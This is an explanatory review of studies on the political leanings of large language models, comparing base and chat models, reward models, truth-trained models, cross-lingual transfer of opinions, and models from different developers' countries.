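*Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared base and chat versions of Llama, Falcon and Mistral models, along with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It used 89 statements from the Political Compass test and from a joint questionnaire of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which researchers use in many countries. Each statement came in 30 versions, some with the meaning reversed, and another model classified the 88,110 responses.

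For left-wing and right-wing statements separately, Faulborn and colleagues subtracted the share of responses that disagreed from the share that agreed. The overall measure is

bias = (net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) / 2

The score runs from −1 (fully left) to +1 (fully right). A model with a net agreement of 0.6 on left-wing statements and −0.2 on right-wing ones scores −0.4. A model that agrees with everything scores zero, so a general tendency to agree isn't counted as a left lean.

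The base models all scored close to zero, and the chat models scored clearly further left in all three families. This suggests that the lean comes from later training and not from internet text.

But a base model can score zero without being neutral, because it hasn't learned to answer questions and its answers may be inconsistent. One Llama 2 base model looked moderately left-wing when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when the prompt said "please respond". Faulborn and colleagues also had to discard many of the base models' answers. Their results and those for OLMo 3 are compatible if pretraining leaves a weak tendency that base models show inconsistently.

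*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) supports that interpretation. It tested base and chat versions of two Qwen 3 models on questions about economic cause and effect. The base models already leaned towards answers that favour government intervention, and the chat models leaned further. A Chinese company makes Qwen, so a model can lean this way without American post-training. The newest models in the study have moved towards market-friendly answers, so the economic side of the lean may be weakening.

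Faulborn and colleagues found that the chat models' economic and cultural scores were nearly equal. If the lean were specifically American, the models should give clearly liberal social answers and only moderately left economic ones, so this result fits a general centre-left profile slightly better. However, the two scores are based on different statements, so equal scores don't necessarily mean equally radical positions.

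### Do the raters pass on their politics?

Human raters are a popular explanation for the lean that later training adds. Santurkar and colleagues suspected that the people who write and judge training answers tend to be young, well educated and liberal. If most of them were also American, their preferences could push the model towards the views of Democratic voters.

Developers usually pass on those preferences through a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r. They train it on pairs of answers so that the scores predict the raters' choices:

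probability of preferring answer 1 = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If the reward model scores one answer 2 and another 1, the first should beat the second about 73% of the time. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores, so a political slant in the reward model can affect everything the language model writes.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair had a left-wing and a right-wing statement on the same topic, in a similar style. All three models gave the left-wing statements higher scores on average, as the theory of liberal raters predicts.

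*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared seven reward models with the demographic groups in OpinionQA, the survey data that Santurkar and colleagues had used, and found a very different result. The models best matched less-educated people from the American South. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high for similarity to the models, and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

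Two reward models, UltraRM and one from OpenAssistant, appear to be in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the conflict. The difference in method probably explains it. Fulay and colleagues checked which of two opposing statements scored higher. Yang converted the scores for all the answers to a question into percentages and compared these with a group's answers. By Yang's method, a reward model that scores every answer about the same will look most like a group whose members disagree with one another, whatever their politics. Such a model could easily still score the left-wing answer slightly higher.

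The test with paired statements is better evidence about the direction of the slant. It still doesn't show that the slant comes from the raters, because a reward model starts as a pretrained language model and may already have a lean. Since Yang's comparison groups were all American, the results also can't show whether the reward models are closer to Democrats than to European social democrats.

### Training for truth, and for fairness

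The main alternative to an American source is that the lean comes from general training aims, such as honesty or fairness. If either aim alone produced the lean, a developer with the same aim in any country would probably get a model with a similar lean.

In 2024, Fulay and colleagues tested whether training models to prefer true statements also gives them a political lean. They took Pythia base models of three sizes and trained them as reward models on four sets of true and false statements: facts from Wikipedia, school science, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple facts generated by other models. Very little of this material was political, and they removed what they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, the trained models still scored left-wing statements higher than right-wing ones, and the larger models usually leaned further left.

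The researchers considered whether style caused the slant. If false statements and right-wing statements both contained more words such as "not", a model might confuse the two. A much simpler program that learned only from short word sequences showed a similar slant on the generated facts, so style may explain the slant on that dataset. The program didn't show the same pattern on the other three datasets.

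The experiment doesn't show whether truthfulness itself makes models lean left, because the Pythia models had already been pretrained on the Pile, where left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by about 2.5 to 1. Training for truth may have strengthened an association from pretraining, perhaps because left-wing statements more often resemble the encyclopaedic and scientific writing in which true sentences had appeared. Repeating the experiment with a base model pretrained on a politically balanced collection would separate the effect of the general training aim from that of the source material.

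The results by topic count more strongly against truthfulness as a full explanation. The truth-trained models favoured the left most on labour unions, by about 0.23 points of reward, and slightly favoured the right on taxes. On the death penalty, they scored right-wing statements about 0.15 points higher than left-wing ones, whereas the chat models in IssueBench wrote mostly against it. The reward models trained on human preferences did favour the left on the death penalty, so something other than truthfulness must account for that position.

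Training for fairness could plausibly explain some of the rest. A model that has learned not to demean any group will probably write favourably about gay rights and cautiously about deporting migrants. The centre-left holds these positions in many countries, so the model need not have learned them from an American party. But avoiding discrimination doesn't obviously lead to support for rent control or a wealth tax, so this aim would explain the social side of the lean better than the economic side. None of these experiments trained a model for fairness alone, so there is less direct evidence for this explanation than for the text or the raters.

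Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that their idea of what counts as political is Western and especially American. A left-wing score in their test therefore has the same ambiguity as a left-leaning label in the training data.

### Can English training set opinions in German?

Weeber and colleagues, in a paper at the 2026 EACL language-technology conference, found that training models on English manifestos alone shifted the models' opinions by similar amounts in all five languages tested. An American source could therefore explain the lean in Germany or Italy, which would be less plausible if models acquired separate opinions in each language.

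The researchers took 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from party manifestos originally written in English. They put each statement into two prompts, one for each order of the answer options, making 20,000 examples. They then trained two versions each of Phi-3.5, with about 4 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, one to prefer the left-wing response and the other the right-wing response. They used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

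The models' opinions shifted further to the right than to the left, probably because both models started out on the left. After training, opinions differed significantly between languages only on the welfare state, and only in the right-wing version of Llama. When the models wrote political summaries instead of choosing an answer, the left-trained versions leaned furthest left and the right-trained versions least, as expected, though nearly all still leaned left.

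This result removes an important objection to the idea that the lean comes from American material. A company in California could fine-tune a model entirely in English and change what it tells a user in Munich about the welfare state. But the experiment doesn't show that the lean arose this way. English manifestos also come from countries such as Britain, Ireland and Australia, so the experiment's training data was not specifically American.

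Weeber and colleagues leave the mechanism open. English may dominate because models learn so much from it that they handle other languages partly through English concepts, or opinions may spread equally well from any language. Training a model on German manifestos and testing it in English would help to tell these explanations apart. If opinions spread just as well from German, the language of the training data would be weak evidence of where a model's opinions came from.

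Easy transfer also helps explain why models often fail to match national opinion. An American source would produce the same answers in Germany as in the United States, but so would a British source, or a general aim that a developer applied only in English. The finding makes an American source more credible, but it does not make Democratic content much more likely.

### Does the developer's country matter?

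If American companies' decisions produced the lean, models from elsewhere should differ. Two studies appear to disagree about whether they do.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever official United Nations languages each model supports. Each model then judged how favourable its own description was, without being told who had written it. The researchers tagged the figures with causes such as equality, free markets or support for the European Union, and averaged the judgements for each tag.

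Models from Western countries were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Models from China were more critical of opponents of the Chinese government, and those from Arab countries were less favourable to advocates of multiculturalism. Changing the prompt language produced differences in similar directions.

By contrast, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* placed 66 models from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel on a map of Swiss politics and found that the developer's country had no effect on where they fell (p = 0.872).

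Both results can be true because the studies asked about different things. The political figures on whom Chinese and American models differed most included Hong Kong opposition politicians, Chinese human rights activists and communist leaders. A Chinese company has strong reasons to control what its model writes about these people but few to care whether Switzerland introduces a minimum wage, so its model could describe a Chinese dissident coldly and still support the minimum wage.

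The two studies also differed in language. That comparison of political figures compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English, so it combined the effects of language and developer. In the Swiss study, all the models answered in German. It also had no models from Russia or the Arab countries, which supplied some of the clearest contrasts in the other study.

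The calculations also differed. Buyl and colleagues subtracted the average for each region and each tag, so their regional results show only relative preferences. If Western models rated campaigners for equality at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and Chinese models rated them at 0.8, the Western models would look more progressive, although both groups rated the campaigners very favourably. The Swiss map places models relative to actual politicians, so a small difference between developers may be hard to see among models that are all on the same side of parliament.

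*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) helps to explain how national differences could arise. Bladon and Bent gave seven pairs of base and chat models short accounts of disputes between two countries and asked which side had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models had little preference for or against China. After further training, all three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to 18 to 1 in China's favour.

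Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China, and seven pairs are too few to be sure of the pattern. By a simple count, the match with the developer's side was not statistically significant. Still, the results show that later training can considerably change a model's leaning on foreign affairs. Bladon and Bent can't tell whether companies intended this, and the disputes they used did not involve taxes or welfare.

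For domestic policy, the Swiss result weakens the claim that American companies' own choices produce the lean. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the lean comes from American text. Barmettler argues that agreement between Chinese and Western models counts against pretraining data in general as the source, but this assumes that the models' pretraining data differ in the relevant ways. Developers in many countries draw on the same English web pages, and some also train on the output of American models. Either practice could give a Chinese model a lean that comes from American material.

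Models from different companies in the same country also differ in their political lean. Among the American models that Buyl and colleagues tested in English, Google's Gemini was much more favourable to progressive figures than xAI's Grok, which was relatively favourable to advocates of national sovereignty. Grok's answers on Swedish issues were also further right than those of the other models tested on them. A company can therefore move its model away from any lean that shared sources produce.

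The researchers did not measure any company's politics, however. One of them, Tijl De Bie, told Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that the models match the views people commonly attribute to their creators. The researchers also did not try to identify the cause of this match.

Teuken, from the German-based project OpenGPT-X, was designed to reflect European values better than models centred on English. In French and Spanish, its descriptions of political figures were among the most progressive in the comparison, and more progressive than those of most American models. Teuken is a small model, and these descriptions don't show which economic policies it favours. But if moving away from English-centred training can produce a more progressive model, American material isn't the only possible source of a left lean.
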